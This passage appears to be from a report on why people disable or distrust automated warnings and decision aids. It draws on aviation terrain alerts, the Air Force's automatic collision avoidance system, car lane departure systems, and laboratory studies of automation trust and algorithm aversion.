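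The pilot on this flight may not have distrusted the alerts. He had flown his first tour in this type of airplane only 15 days earlier. The NTSB says he either switched the alerts off or did not check that they were on, so he may have left the switch as another pilot had set it.

Flying with terrain alerts off was widespread, however. Investigators of a 2013 crash in Saint Mary's, Alaska, found that the airplane's terrain alerts had been off for 9,277 of its 12,206 operating hours, or 76%. The NTSB cites research on the "cry wolf" effect, in which frequent nuisance alerts make people lose confidence in an alarm and disable or ignore it. This probably happened to some pilots. But once a pilot switches the alerts off, they stay off on later flights even if nobody distrusts them.

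Hageland Aviation, which operated the airplane in the 2013 crash, had another crash near Togiak in 2016. According to NTSB slides (NTSB, 2018), Hageland's pilots routinely switched off nuisance alerts when flying low, contrary to the manufacturer's guidance. In a simulation of the Togiak flight, the alerts sounded almost continuously. Pilots can't use an alarm that sounds throughout a flight to judge when the danger is greatest, so ignoring it is not disuse in the strict sense. Switching it off is more harmful because it also removes the alerts in the parts of a flight where they would be useful. The NTSB listed Hageland's tolerance of the practice as a contributing factor in the crash.

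In the Promech case, the agency blamed the pilot's decision to continue into cloud and a company culture that tacitly endorsed flying in dangerous weather. It did not include the silenced alerts in the probable cause. The alerts might have given the pilot time to climb or turn, but he might also have dismissed them. About half a minute before the crash, he cleared a ridge by only about 600 feet, low enough to set off the kind of alert that tour pilots heard every day.

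The NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to find a way to protect such low-flying airplanes with fewer nuisance alerts. Plane & Pilot's *FAA Says Don't Mute TAWS Alerts* reports that the FAA also sent operators a notice about the dangers of routinely silencing terrain alerts and advised them to review their training. Better training could help pilots remember to switch the alerts back on, but it would not close the 200-foot gap between the two federal rules.

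### Business aviation in 2026

Airlines have almost eliminated controlled flight into terrain, but operators of business aircraft have not. NBAA (2026), the American business aviation association, credits terrain awareness and warning systems with a 98% reduction in these accidents among airlines over two decades. It also reports 38 such accidents involving jets and turboprops between 2017 and 2025, with 114 deaths. The totals do not show how many crews received a warning, so they can't be used to estimate the harm from ignoring one.

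Richard Meikle, who leads the association's work on these accidents, described response rates to the warnings as "generally quite poor." He added that the rates seem to vary little between clear weather and cloud, day and night, or mountains and flat land. If pilots were ignoring only the warnings they could see were unneeded, they should respond much more often at night and in cloud. Similar rates in all conditions suggest that some pilots are dismissing warnings they cannot check. That would be serious, but the association has not published the rates.

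The association launched a survey in March 2026 to find out why crews do not respond in time, and it was still under way in May. Meikle suspects that some pilots think they have more time than they do and that others do not regard the warnings as legitimate. Pilots also may not learn the logic behind the alerts, and some find them a nuisance. Pilots have reported alerts on a long visual approach to Henderson Executive Airport, near Las Vegas.

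Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Pilots who overestimate how much time they have need practice in a simulator, while pilots who distrust warnings because of old equipment need evidence that the new equipment works. If an approach keeps setting off alerts, the manufacturer may have to change the equipment or the airport may have to change its procedures. Business aircraft may also get more unwanted alerts than airliners because they use smaller airports, and Honeywell's database covers only runways of at least 3,500 feet, or 2,000 feet in some models.

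### Responding whatever the pilot believes

Airlines deal with distrust mainly by requiring pilots to act on a warning even if they are convinced it is false, and to investigate afterward. ICAO advises crews not to try to classify an alert as false, nuisance or genuine when it sounds. IATA tells them to follow a warning without hesitation. At night or in cloud, they should also respond to cautions immediately, without diagnosing them first. For a warning, the pilot disconnects the autopilot, applies maximum thrust and climbs steeply until the warning stops and the aircraft is safe.

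This rule makes sense because the crew may not have time to check first. The check is also unreliable, since a crew that has set its altimeter wrongly may rely on it and conclude that the warning is false. Gurney criticized airline procedures that let crews skip the climb if they could see that they were clear of the ground. He thought this exception was dangerous because a visual illusion or a wrongly set altimeter could have caused the problem in the first place. One or more of these issues contributed to four of the 12 incidents he had studied. IATA still allows some judgment in clear daylight, when a crew should take corrective action until the alert stops or a safe path is assured.

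Obeying every hard warning causes an airline little disruption. At the British rate, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would get about nine or ten hard warnings a year, of which seven or eight would be unneeded. The Alaskan tour pilots could not have obeyed every warning, because they would have had to abandon one legal flight after another. Requiring pilots to obey every warning is therefore practical only once unwanted alerts are rare.

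Crews also have to follow the rule. NBAA's recommended procedures already tell business pilots to act immediately on a warning, so the poor response rates Meikle describes show that a written rule is not enough. IATA wants airlines' monitoring systems to flag every flight recording that contains one of these alerts, which would let an airline find crews that did not respond. The British authority recommended a simulator exercise in which pilots fly toward a mountain in clear conditions and wait for the "pull up" warning before climbing. Pilots see how late the warning comes and that responding to it still saves the aircraft. No published comparison shows how much either measure improves responses.

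### The Air Force's automatic system

The US Air Force went further and built a system that takes control of the aircraft, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS). *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, by Niedober, Ho and colleagues, describes how engineers developed it for the F-16 fighter over three decades. A 2005–06 analysis found that ground warning systems had not reduced the rate of controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) accidents in fighters. Pilots sometimes turned the warnings off, and a pilot who is disoriented or unconscious can't respond to one.

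The designers ranked the system's goals in an unusual order: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, and only then avoid a collision. To find out what pilots would consider a nuisance, the team had them fly toward terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The tests showed that pilots would accept an automatic recovery only if it began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment the aircraft could avoid the ground.

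That limit means a useful warning will sometimes be a nuisance. An alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to react, so the warning must come at least 2 seconds before the last possible moment, which is at least half a second too early for the pilot's comfort. An automatic recovery needs no reaction time, so it can start within the 1.5 seconds. The system rolls the aircraft level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control to the pilot when the danger has passed.

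According to Niedober and colleagues, the 1.5-second limit is the same for all aircraft, and only the recovery maneuver varies by type. The limit matters most in fighters, whose pilots deliberately fly fast and low. Airliners seldom need to fly close to mountains, so their systems can warn much earlier without interrupting normal flying. The Alaskan tour airplanes flew close to terrain, more like fighters than airliners, but their warning system was designed for flight at greater heights.

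The engineers whom Niedober and colleagues surveyed called their attitude "healthy skepticism." They withheld trust until they had test data. Even after tests indicated that the system would prevent a collision in 98% of cases, they rated their trust slightly below what its capability justified. Their skepticism is closer to the protective view of distrust than anything the tour pilots did, because it led them to test and improve the system. But the survey covered only people who had worked on the system, and it took place before the system entered regular service, which the Air Force had scheduled for 2014, so it is not evidence of whether ordinary fighter pilots would keep the system on.

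Bateman thought airliners could eventually have automatic recovery too. He told AeroSafety World (2008) that pilots would accept it only if it almost never activated by mistake. The system he described would wait a relatively long time after the usual series of warnings before taking control, so it would act only if the crew had failed to respond.

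## Lane departure warnings in cars

Car drivers can silence a warning that annoys them, as the Alaskan tour pilots did. Researchers have inspected cars to see how many drivers had switched off lane departure warnings, both before and after carmakers redesigned them.

### How the warnings work and why they annoy drivers

A camera behind the windshield films the road, and software tracks the car's distance from the lane lines. If the car starts to cross a line and the driver has not signaled, the system beeps, flashes a symbol, or shakes the steering wheel or seat. Many newer cars also have lane departure prevention, or lane keeping assist, which steers slightly or brakes lightly on one side to bring the car back, while lane centering steers continuously. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) notes that the European Union has required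 lane keeping assist in all new vehicles since July 2024.

Lane departure warning software uses the turn signal to distinguish lane changes from drifts, but many drivers don't signal. In *Characterization of Lane Keeping and Departure Scenarios Using Large-Scale Naturalistic Driving Data*, Ali, Terranova and colleagues (2026) found about 3 million lane changes and 0.3 million departures from the lane or road in recordings of everyday driving. If drivers signaled for 90% of the lane changes, the other 10% would set off about as many alerts as all the departures. None of those departures led to a crash or near-crash, so drivers may have seen little need for an alert in those cases either.

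Most of these are nuisance alerts, because the car really is crossing a line. The camera can also misread the road. At roadworks, it may follow the old lines instead of the temporary ones and warn a driver who is in the correct lane. Where the paint has worn away, it may detect no lane and give no warning when the car drifts.

### What the inspections found

In a series of studies, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American auto insurers, sent observers to dealerships to check the settings of cars brought in for service. The cars kept their settings from one trip to the next. In the earliest study, in 2015, only a third of 184 Hondas had lane departure warning on, according to ITS International. All but one had forward collision warning on, which alerts the driver to a likely crash with a vehicle ahead.

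*Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2018) reported on 983 vehicles from nine makers that observers inspected in 2016. Lane systems were on in 51% of them and front crash prevention in 93%. Use of lane systems varied by design. According to IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017), they were on in 54% of vehicles with vibrating warnings and 46% of those with audible warnings. The figure was 86% for the Volvo XC90, in which drivers had to go through several menu steps to turn the system off.

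Observers returned to dealerships in the Washington, DC, area in 2023. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, found lane systems turned on in 87% of 2,384 vehicles from model years 2017 to 2023. The table shows the results by automaker.

| Maker | Vehicles | Any lane feature on | Prevention on, where fitted | Main warning | Off switch |
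|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazda | 718 | 99% | 97% | Driver chooses vibration or sound | Button or menu |
| Volvo | 724 | 93% | 89% | Vibration | Button or menu |
| Ford | 325 | 78% | 35% | Vibration | Button |
| Honda | 374 | 75% | 56% | Vibration, then sound | Button or menu |
| Hyundai | 202 | 63% | 58% | Sound | Button |
| Kia | 41 | 56% | 46% | Sound | Button |

After adjusting for maker, mileage and other factors, Cox and colleagues found that cars with lane departure prevention were 54% more likely to have the system on than cars that could only warn, though the sample included just 22 warning-only cars. Cars with the off switch in a menu were 15% more likely to have the system on than cars with an off button.

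The 87% overstates how much use had grown, because the observers spent extra time at Mazda and Volvo dealerships. Those two makers had the highest rates and supplied 60% of the cars. The rate among the other four makers was 73%, still well above 51%. Cox and colleagues also found increases at Ford, Honda and Volvo between 2016 and 2023 when they compared only cars that had prevention.

Wiacek, Firey and Mynatt's *EDR Reported Driver Usage of Crash Avoidance Systems for Honda Vehicles* used crash recorder data from 150 Hondas that had crashed between 2017 and 2021, and found the lane system on in 49%. This is lower than the 75% found at dealerships in 2023. The gap could reflect newer cars, a different region or a difference between drivers who crash and drivers who don't.

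### Whether distrust faded

IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) attributes the increase in use to better designs and growing acceptance of crash avoidance systems, but the evidence for better designs is much stronger.

The drivers in the earlier studies may not have distrusted the feature. In surveys by Reagan and colleagues, owners who had it off were more likely to call the warnings distracting and unnecessary. A driver can believe that every alert is accurate and still not want to hear it. Whatever put drivers off lane warnings also did not spread to the other warnings in the same car, since nearly all the Hondas had forward collision warning on. In the Oregon clinics, by contrast, bad alerts had made staff suspicious of all alerts. However, front crash prevention was often harder to turn off than lane warnings, which accounts for some of the difference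 in use between the two features.

Two design changes could explain much of the increase. The share of inspected cars with prevention rose from 44% in 2016 to 99% in 2023, and the share with the off switch in a menu rose from almost none to about half. Cars with prevention were 35% more likely to have the system on in the 2016 data and 54% more likely in the 2023 data. If these differences and the 15% difference for menus are causal, the two changes would have raised use from 51% to between 64% and 68%. Use was 73% for the four makers other than Mazda and Volvo, and the change from sounds to vibration could explain the remaining gap.

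The menu probably works by making the feature more trouble to turn off, which has nothing to do with trust. Drivers also tend to leave settings as they find them. Cox and colleagues illustrate this with speed limit warnings. A 2017 Mazda manual lists these warnings as off by default, and only 2% of the Mazdas had the audible version on. The other 98% of drivers had not necessarily tried the sound and come to distrust it. Likewise, a lane system may be on only because the driver never opened the menu.

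Prevention is different because it may deserve more trust. In *Exploring Relationships Between Observed Activation Rates and Functional Attributes*, Reagan, Cicchino and Montalbano tested systems from four makers by letting cars drift. Volvo and Chevrolet drivers left prevention on more often, and the systems in those cars steered earlier and were better at limiting how far the car strayed over the line. This is what one would expect if drivers judged the systems on their merits.

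The best evidence that drivers accept the feature comes from Mazdas. In 452 of them, one press of a button would have turned the system off until someone turned it back on, yet 99% had it on. A hard-to-find menu can't explain that, though the factory setting might. The 2016 inspections included only two Mazdas with prevention, both with the system on, so there is no sign that Mazda drivers had distrusted it earlier.

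Prevention also makes the driver's trust less important. A warning helps only if the driver responds, and IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* (2017) reports that 34% of drivers in 631 lane-drift crashes were physically incapacitated, for example asleep or ill. Prevention can start to bring the car back without a response. As with the Air Force's automatic recovery system, the driver mainly needs to leave it on.

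To find out whether distrust fades, researchers would have to follow drivers from an old car to a new one. They would need to know whether each driver had switched off the old system, how the new one was set at delivery, and the date of every later change. They would also need trust ratings from before and after the change of car, and a record of how the driver responded to each alert. They could then compare drivers who had turned off an old beeping system with first-time users in the same new model. If the experienced group turned the new system off more often, their distrust had lasted. If both groups left it on but the experienced group gave it lower trust ratings and responded to fewer warnings, the design had kept the feature on without restoring trust.

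The inspections recorded each car only once, so they can't substitute for this. In both the 2016 and 2023 studies, cars with more miles were less likely to have the lane system on. That could be because some drivers lose patience as the alerts add up, or because people who drive a lot like the feature less from the start.

### What switching the feature off costs

The usual estimate of the warnings' benefit comes from *Effects of lane departure warning on police-reported crash rates* (Cicchino, 2018), which compared crashes of the same models with and without the feature in 25 states from 2009 to 2015. Cars with it had 11% fewer single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes, and 21% fewer such crashes with injuries, although the injury result narrowly missed statistical significance. IIHS calculated that if every passenger vehicle had carried the feature in 2015, it would have prevented nearly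 85,000 crashes and more than 55,000 injuries.

These figures describe cars that have the feature, whether or not it was on. Scharber (2024), in *Estimating Effectiveness of Lane Keeping Assist Systems in Fatal Road Departure Crashes*, explains that dividing such a figure by the share of systems in use gives the effect of a system that is on. If half were on, an 11% reduction across all equipped cars would mean a 22% reduction for those with it on. The benefit lost to disuse is the further reduction that full use would bring. Nobody knows how many systems were on in Cicchino's data, so the table uses three rates of use from the inspections.

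| Share of systems on | Reduction in relevant crashes when on | Extra crashes prevented per year by full use | Extra injuries prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (Hondas, 2015) | 33% | 173,000 | 112,000 |
| 45% (warning-only systems, 2016) | 24% | 104,000 | 67,000 |
| 51% (all lane systems, 2016) | 22% | 82,000 | 53,000 |

By this estimate, disuse would waste about half of the possible benefit or more. The real loss in 2015 was much smaller, because few cars had the feature then. A driver with the system on would have little chance of noticing its benefit, but might hear unneeded alerts every day. If all of the roughly 250 million passenger vehicles in the United States had the system and half of the systems were on, preventing 85,000 crashes a year would mean about one prevented crash per 1,500 years of driving with the system on.

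The calculation assumes that people who switched the warning off would have gained as much from it as those who left it on, but they may well have gained less. Someone who rarely signals hears more needless alerts and might ignore every alert if forced to keep the system on. The 11% may also be too high, because the feature was optional and the people who paid for it may have been more careful drivers. Cicchino controlled for age, gender and insurance risk, but these can't fully capture how a person drives.

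Newer data from PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator, suggest a smaller benefit. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) covers crashes from 2016 to 2023 in which a single vehicle left the road. Cars that could only warn had 2% fewer of these crashes than cars with no lane feature, a difference that could be due to chance. Cars with prevention had 5% fewer of these crashes, and 9% fewer that involved moderate or worse injuries. For fatal crashes of this kind, Scharber estimates a 24% reduction with prevention, but the data are compatible with anything from 2% to 42%.

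If the 2% estimate for warnings alone is right and applies to all the crashes Cicchino studied, full use would prevent fewer than 20,000 extra crashes a year, not 104,000. It might prevent none, in which case switching off a warning-only system was not disuse. Switching off lane departure prevention is more plausibly disuse. But a 5% reduction in crashes with 87% of systems on implies a reduction of only about 6% with all of them on. If 51% had been on, the same 5% would imply about 10% with full use.

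If use rose as much as the inspections suggest, newer cars should show a larger benefit, but PARTS found no significant difference between model years 2015–2019 and 2020–2023. This is only weak evidence against the rise, because an increase in use from 51% to 87% would raise a 4% reduction to only about 7%, and the study could easily have missed a change that small.

Better data on whether these features were on at the time of a crash would settle much of this. MITRE, the nonprofit that runs PARTS, said in January 2025 that future studies would try to establish this, but PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), published in August, still could not. It found that cars with warning, prevention and lane centering made up an unexpectedly large share of road-departure crashes among drivers aged 65 and over. Those drivers may switch the features off more often, or the features may help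 them less. Cox and colleagues found no significant difference in use by age, which makes the second explanation somewhat more likely.

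## Laboratory experiments on users who have seen a tool fail

Researchers can seldom tell from crash records and hospital logs why someone ignored a tool. In a laboratory, they can randomly choose who sees a tool fail and compare those people with others who used the same tool without seeing a failure. They can also make the tool fail again and record who notices.

### A simulated life-support system

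The best evidence for the protective view comes from experiments with a simulated spacecraft at the Berlin Institute of Technology. The simulation keeps the cabin's oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure within set limits until something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor. The operator then has to identify the fault, send the right repair order and control the affected part by hand during the one-minute repair. As side tasks, the operator also has to write down a reading once a minute and click on a symbol that appears at unpredictable times.

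When an automated aid detects a fault, it raises an alarm, names the cause and lists the steps to take. The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the past four minutes. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the software can record what each person checked and when. Checking readings when there is no alarm guards against missing a fault the aid failed to detect (an omission error), and checking them after an alarm, before sending the repair order, guards against acting on a wrong diagnosis (a commission error).

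Bahner and colleagues recruited 24 engineering students for this task and analyzed the results of 23. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it, but only half saw it fail in training. For that half, the aid missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter gave feedback to make sure they knew about both misses. In the main test, all the students worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

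At the first of these misses, 8 of the 10 students who had only heard the warning failed to respond before conditions in the cabin became extremely critical, compared with 2 of the 11 who had seen misses in training. The groups were small, but a gap that wide would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.01). The students who had seen misses had been watching more closely all along, opening about 19 readings a minute in the two minutes before a fault, versus 14 in the other group.

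By the second miss the gap had almost closed, at 22% and 18%. The warned students had learned from one miss during the test what they had not learned from the warning, so experience worked quickly and much better than a warning. Showing trainees a failure matters most in jobs where the first missed fault could be a disaster, because in other jobs people can learn the same thing from the first miss at work.

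Learning not to count on the alarm did not protect students from the wrong diagnosis. Overall, 74% of them followed it, with no difference between the groups. In earlier work by the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues describe, students who saw wrong diagnoses in training verified later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm.

Bahner and colleagues regard this as partly good news, because it suggests that operators can tell an aid's reliable functions from its unreliable ones. The students who had seen misses had also seen 19 correct diagnoses before the wrong one appeared, so their trust in the diagnoses fit their experience. But 19 is a small sample. An aid that gives a wrong diagnosis one time in seven would still get 19 in a row right about 5% of the time.

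The result may help explain why radiologists could dismiss nearly all of the old mammography software's marks and still feel reassured when it marked nothing. After years of false marks, they would have learned to doubt the marks but not the unmarked images. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include a failure of each function operators will rely on.

### Checking that outlasted the loss of trust

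These error rates vary widely even within one laboratory. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that only 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in an earlier experiment with nearly the same task. Some of the 24 participants had seen the aid fail in training, which reduced their complacency but did not eliminate it. Even if half the participants had seen no failures in training and all five people who made the error were in that half, its error rate would have been 42%, still far below 74%. Neither the 21% nor the 74% should be expected to hold in a control room or a hospital.

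Manzey and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 88 engineering students. This version of the aid carried out the repair itself once the operator confirmed the diagnosis. Half the students saw a wrong diagnosis at the start. All the students then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, over half an hour or two hours, before a final wrong one.

The researchers tracked students' trust throughout the two-hour sessions. One early failure caused a sharp drop that took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for. Even then, the trust ratings of students who saw the failure stayed below those of students who had not.

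Students who had seen the early failure checked the aid more than the others throughout the session, even as their trust recovered. They opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. Researchers using only a questionnaire would have concluded that the effect of the failure was wearing off. The extra work was small. Verifying most faults takes two to four readings, so the difference amounts to about one more reading for every five to nine diagnoses, and the groups did not differ significantly in the time they spent on verification. The students who had seen the failure kept using the aid, came to trust it more and went on checking it, which is the behavior that defenders of distrust hope for.

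The early failure also seemed to protect students from the final wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure, 9 followed this diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen one. The table divides these errors by how many correct diagnoses came first.

| Students' experience | Errors after 5 correct diagnoses | Errors after 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
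| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Almost all of the difference comes from the half-hour sessions. After two hours, the two groups made nearly the same number of errors. Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, but with only 11 errors, they could easily have missed one. The experiment is good evidence that seeing a failure protects people against errors for the next half hour. The extra checking lasted two hours, but it is uncertain whether the protection did.

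Students who checked the readings also did not always notice the problem. Of the 11 who followed the final wrong diagnosis, 6 had skipped a reading they needed. Another 4 had opened every necessary reading but could not correctly report what they had seen, and 1 knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway. In the paper's first experiment, 11 of the 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had looked at everything they needed to reject it. A hospital that measured vigilance by how often doctors open a patient's chart after an alert would include this kind of inattentive checking.

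In another experiment, 45 participants trained for three and a half hours in a simulated control room with an aid that either was fully reliable, tended to miss faults or tended to misdiagnose them. A week later, they worked for three hours with an aid that failed in both ways. Those who had trained with missed faults were very prone to follow wrong diagnoses, so the protection was again limited to the kind of failure they knew. The differences in trust that the training had created disappeared during the test session. This suggests that, at least in a laboratory, trust adapts fairly quickly once people use the tool again.

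### Abandoning the better forecaster

The best-known evidence for disuse comes from five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, which had 2,367 participants in total. In three of the studies, participants predicted how well business students had done from facts in their applications, such as test scores and work experience. In the other two, they ranked American states by the number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes, and each participant eventually had to bet on either the model or a human forecaster.

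The largest study had 1,036 participants, recruited online. They received five facts about each state, including its population rank and number of major airports. One group saw no results before choosing. The others completed ten practice rounds in which they saw how far off their own forecasts were, the model's, or both. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for one more forecast would depend on the model's forecast or their own. A perfect forecast earned $1, and each rank of error cost 15 cents.

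The original paper presents the choices in a graph. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the data, gives the counts.

| What participants had seen | Number who chose the model |
|---|---|
| No results | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own results | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's results | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Seeing the model's mistakes reduced the share of participants who chose it from 57% to 43%. Seeing their own mistakes did not put participants off their own forecasts in the same way, even though in the practice rounds that showed both, their forecasts were off by 8.3 ranks on average and the model's by 4.4. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better than they did. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform, though in a smaller version of the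 airline study this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

Participants who had seen the model's results were, on average, about as confident in the model as in the human forecaster, but most bet on the human. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people generally chose the model only when they were more confident in it than in the human.

But distrust after mistakes explains only part of the disuse, since 46% of people who had seen no results preferred their own forecasts. The financial loss was also small. The model would have earned the average participant about 20 cents more, so the fall from 57% to 43% cost roughly 3 cents per person, if those who switched were typical forecasters.

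In one of the business-student studies, participants chose whether to bet on the model or on another participant. They were more willing to bet on the model than people whose alternative was their own judgment, though this comparison is across separate experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger in people whom an algorithm threatens to replace. If so, a doctor or pilot may be less willing to use a tool again after it fails than someone choosing between two outside advisers.

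The model in these experiments also performed equally well throughout, with no breakdown or repair. Its mistakes were the ordinary errors of forecasting with limited information. The studies therefore show that people may reject a good tool for being imperfect, but not how they treat a faulty tool after it has been fixed.

### Repeating the result

A later replication of the airline study found the same effect. Among the 438 people in the two groups that repeated the original comparison, 67% of those who had seen no results chose the model, compared with 47% of those who had seen both its results and their own. This drop of about 20 percentage points was larger than the 12 points in the original study. People started with more trust in the model than in the first study, perhaps because they had become more used to algorithms, so there was more room for their trust to fall.

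The same replication tested three ways to reduce the aversion. Paying participants a fixed amount and telling them simply to do their best had no significant effect, nor did letting them choose which facts the model would use. Giving them only 12 seconds to decide raised the share who chose the model to 56%, but this time pressure lowered their confidence in themselves without raising their confidence in the model. Redesigned lane systems may have had a similar effect, with fewer drivers switching them off but no change in what drivers thought of them.

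Results are more mixed when participants can consider advice but still make the decision themselves. *Understanding algorithm aversion* found no general preference for human over automated advice, but after bad advice, people reduced their use of automated advice more. *Watch Me Improve* (2021) likewise found that people relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers, but that reliance differed once people had seen them err. Demonstrating that the adviser could learn removed this difference.

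One experiment found no algorithm aversion. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, asked participants to imagine managing flood protection for a city. They had to predict a river's next high or low point and decide how high to stack sandbags, losing money for every centimeter of error. They made a forecast, received advice, and could then revise the forecast. Some participants believed the advice came from an algorithm and others believed it came from an expert, but the numbers were identical. The first of the ten pieces of advice was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens. The other nine were good.

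Leffrang and colleagues measured how far participants moved from their own forecast toward the advice, with a move of halfway counted as a weight of 50%. Over the experiment, participants gave the supposed algorithm's advice an average weight of 40% and the supposed expert's 31%. The researchers found no sign that participants reduced their use of the algorithm's advice more than the expert's right after the bad advice, and use of the algorithm's advice grew more over time.

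This is encouraging evidence against lasting disuse, but both groups received the bad first forecast, so there was no group whose adviser had always been good. The growing weight participants gave the algorithm shows that they came to use it more, but not that they used it as much as they would have without the failure. With only 87 participants in the analysis, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference right after the error. The screen displayed the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which gave participants a reason to treat the bad forecast as an exception. Clinicians who began with the first Epic sepsis model were not shown such a figure.

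The contrast with Dietvorst and colleagues is probably due partly to the choice they offered participants. People may reject an imperfect model outright if using it means giving up control, but they can keep some of its benefit if they are able to move their own answer partway toward the model's. This can't be the whole explanation, because two of the advice experiments found a stronger reaction to mistakes by algorithms.

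### Tools that get better during use

The closest laboratory equivalent of a repaired tool is an aid that becomes more reliable while people use it. In an experiment described by Dalhousie University, participants made 300 quick decisions with an aid whose reliability rose from 50% to 100%. Their trust fell throughout, even after the aid had become perfect.

Participants played geologists sorting soil samples by color. On each trial, the aid recommended "blue" or "orange," and then an image of blue and orange squares appeared for 1.2 seconds. The task was hard because the main color made up only 51% of the image. The aid's reliability rose by ten percentage points after every 50 trials. The instructions mentioned that its accuracy might vary between locations, but nobody told the participants that it was improving or whether their answers were right.

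Participants were right to distrust the aid when it was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss. When it later improved, they had little evidence of the change. Someone who can identify the color correctly 75% of the time without help would disagree with a coin toss on half of the trials and with a perfect aid on a quarter of them. Without feedback, each disagreement could look like another mistake by the aid. A further explanation, from Dalhousie University, is that people who decide early on that the recommendations are worthless may stop assessing them and so never notice the improvement.

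The participants still seem to have made some use of the aid, because their accuracy rose with its reliability. Practice alone probably does not explain the rise, since accuracy fell in another group whose aid was getting worse. The researchers did not directly measure whether participants followed the recommendations. But if participants followed them when unsure, their reliance partly caught up with the aid's improvement while their trust continued to fall.

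In a second experiment, the aid's accuracy started at 70%, rose to 100% by the fourth block of trials and stayed there. This time participants' trust increased until the fourth block and then leveled off, but their own accuracy remained between 80% and 85%. The aid made no errors in the last 150 trials, so each participant made about 23 to 30 errors in those trials by overruling it.

The researchers recommend aiming for about 70% when introducing an aid, although they say the right figure may vary by application. Their comparison doesn't establish that 70% is a safe starting point and 50% is not, because they recruited the second group later instead of assigning people to the two starting levels at random. The second group was also older on average and included more people recruited through social media. But its trust rose over the same 300 trials in which the first group's trust fell, so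 boredom alone is unlikely to have caused the fall.

This is another argument for silent running in hospitals. If a model needs local tuning, staff who never see its early mistakes cannot learn to ignore it because of them. But a hospital that has already shown its staff a poor model would have to show them the improvement, since an unannounced increase in accuracy may not change their minds.

Trust recovered in other experiments where failures were isolated. Yang and colleagues describe an early study by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant over three days. Trust fell sharply after each of two pump faults and otherwise rose slowly. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found that trust in an automated vehicle declined after a malfunction but recovered with error-free use. People who had received transparent information about the system beforehand showed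 no temporary decline.

That last result is compatible with the life-support experiments, because telling people that a tool can fail may prevent a collapse in trust without making them check the tool. People who expect occasional failures may be less shocked by one, which would keep their trust steady. But the students in Berlin also knew that failures could happen, and most of those who had only heard about them still missed the first one.

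The speed of recovery may also depend on the user's skill. In a memory experiment by Yang and colleagues, 75 people tried to recognize pictures with the help of an aid. A correct recommendation raised trust more when the participant had first chosen the wrong picture, and a wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong. Skilled users may therefore regain trust slowly, because they already know the answer in many of the cases that a good tool gets right. For example, an improved sepsis alert would do little to change a doctor's opinion of it if it mostly flagged patients the doctor had already started treating.

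Feedback seems to be the main difference between these cases and the soil experiment. In the life-support task, a successful repair showed that a diagnosis had been right, and in the flood task, participants saw the actual water level after every forecast. *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* argues that repeated decisions, clear feedback and payment could reduce both aversion and the overconfidence that may cause it. Hospital staff often lack such feedback. A nurse who dismisses an alert at the end of a shift may never learn whether the patient developed sepsis.

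### Students, short sessions and small stakes

Most participants in the life-support experiments were engineering students in their twenties, and many in the forecasting studies were students or online workers. Manzey and colleagues consider engineering students fairly similar to the people who would operate such systems. They are more concerned that participants had only a few hours in the laboratory to form habits that take months or years to develop at work. They do not know whether this makes the effects look stronger or weaker than they would be in practice.

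Such short sessions could distort the results in both directions. Vigilance may not have time to fade in two hours, which would make the protective effect look more durable than it is. Two hours is also too short for experienced staff to pass on a tool's bad reputation to newcomers, as they did with mistrust of all alerts in the Oregon clinics. Laboratory participants normally start without any such inherited mistrust.

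The stakes in these experiments were also low. Participants in the simulated cabin were in no danger of suffocating, and betting against the model in the airline study cost about 20 cents on average. Real danger might make people check more carefully, but it would also bring fatigue, interruptions and fear of blame. A doctor who ignores a correct alert risks a patient's life and perhaps a lawsuit, but answering every alert may mean neglecting other patients. The experiments included distracting side tasks but no comparable conflict between duties.

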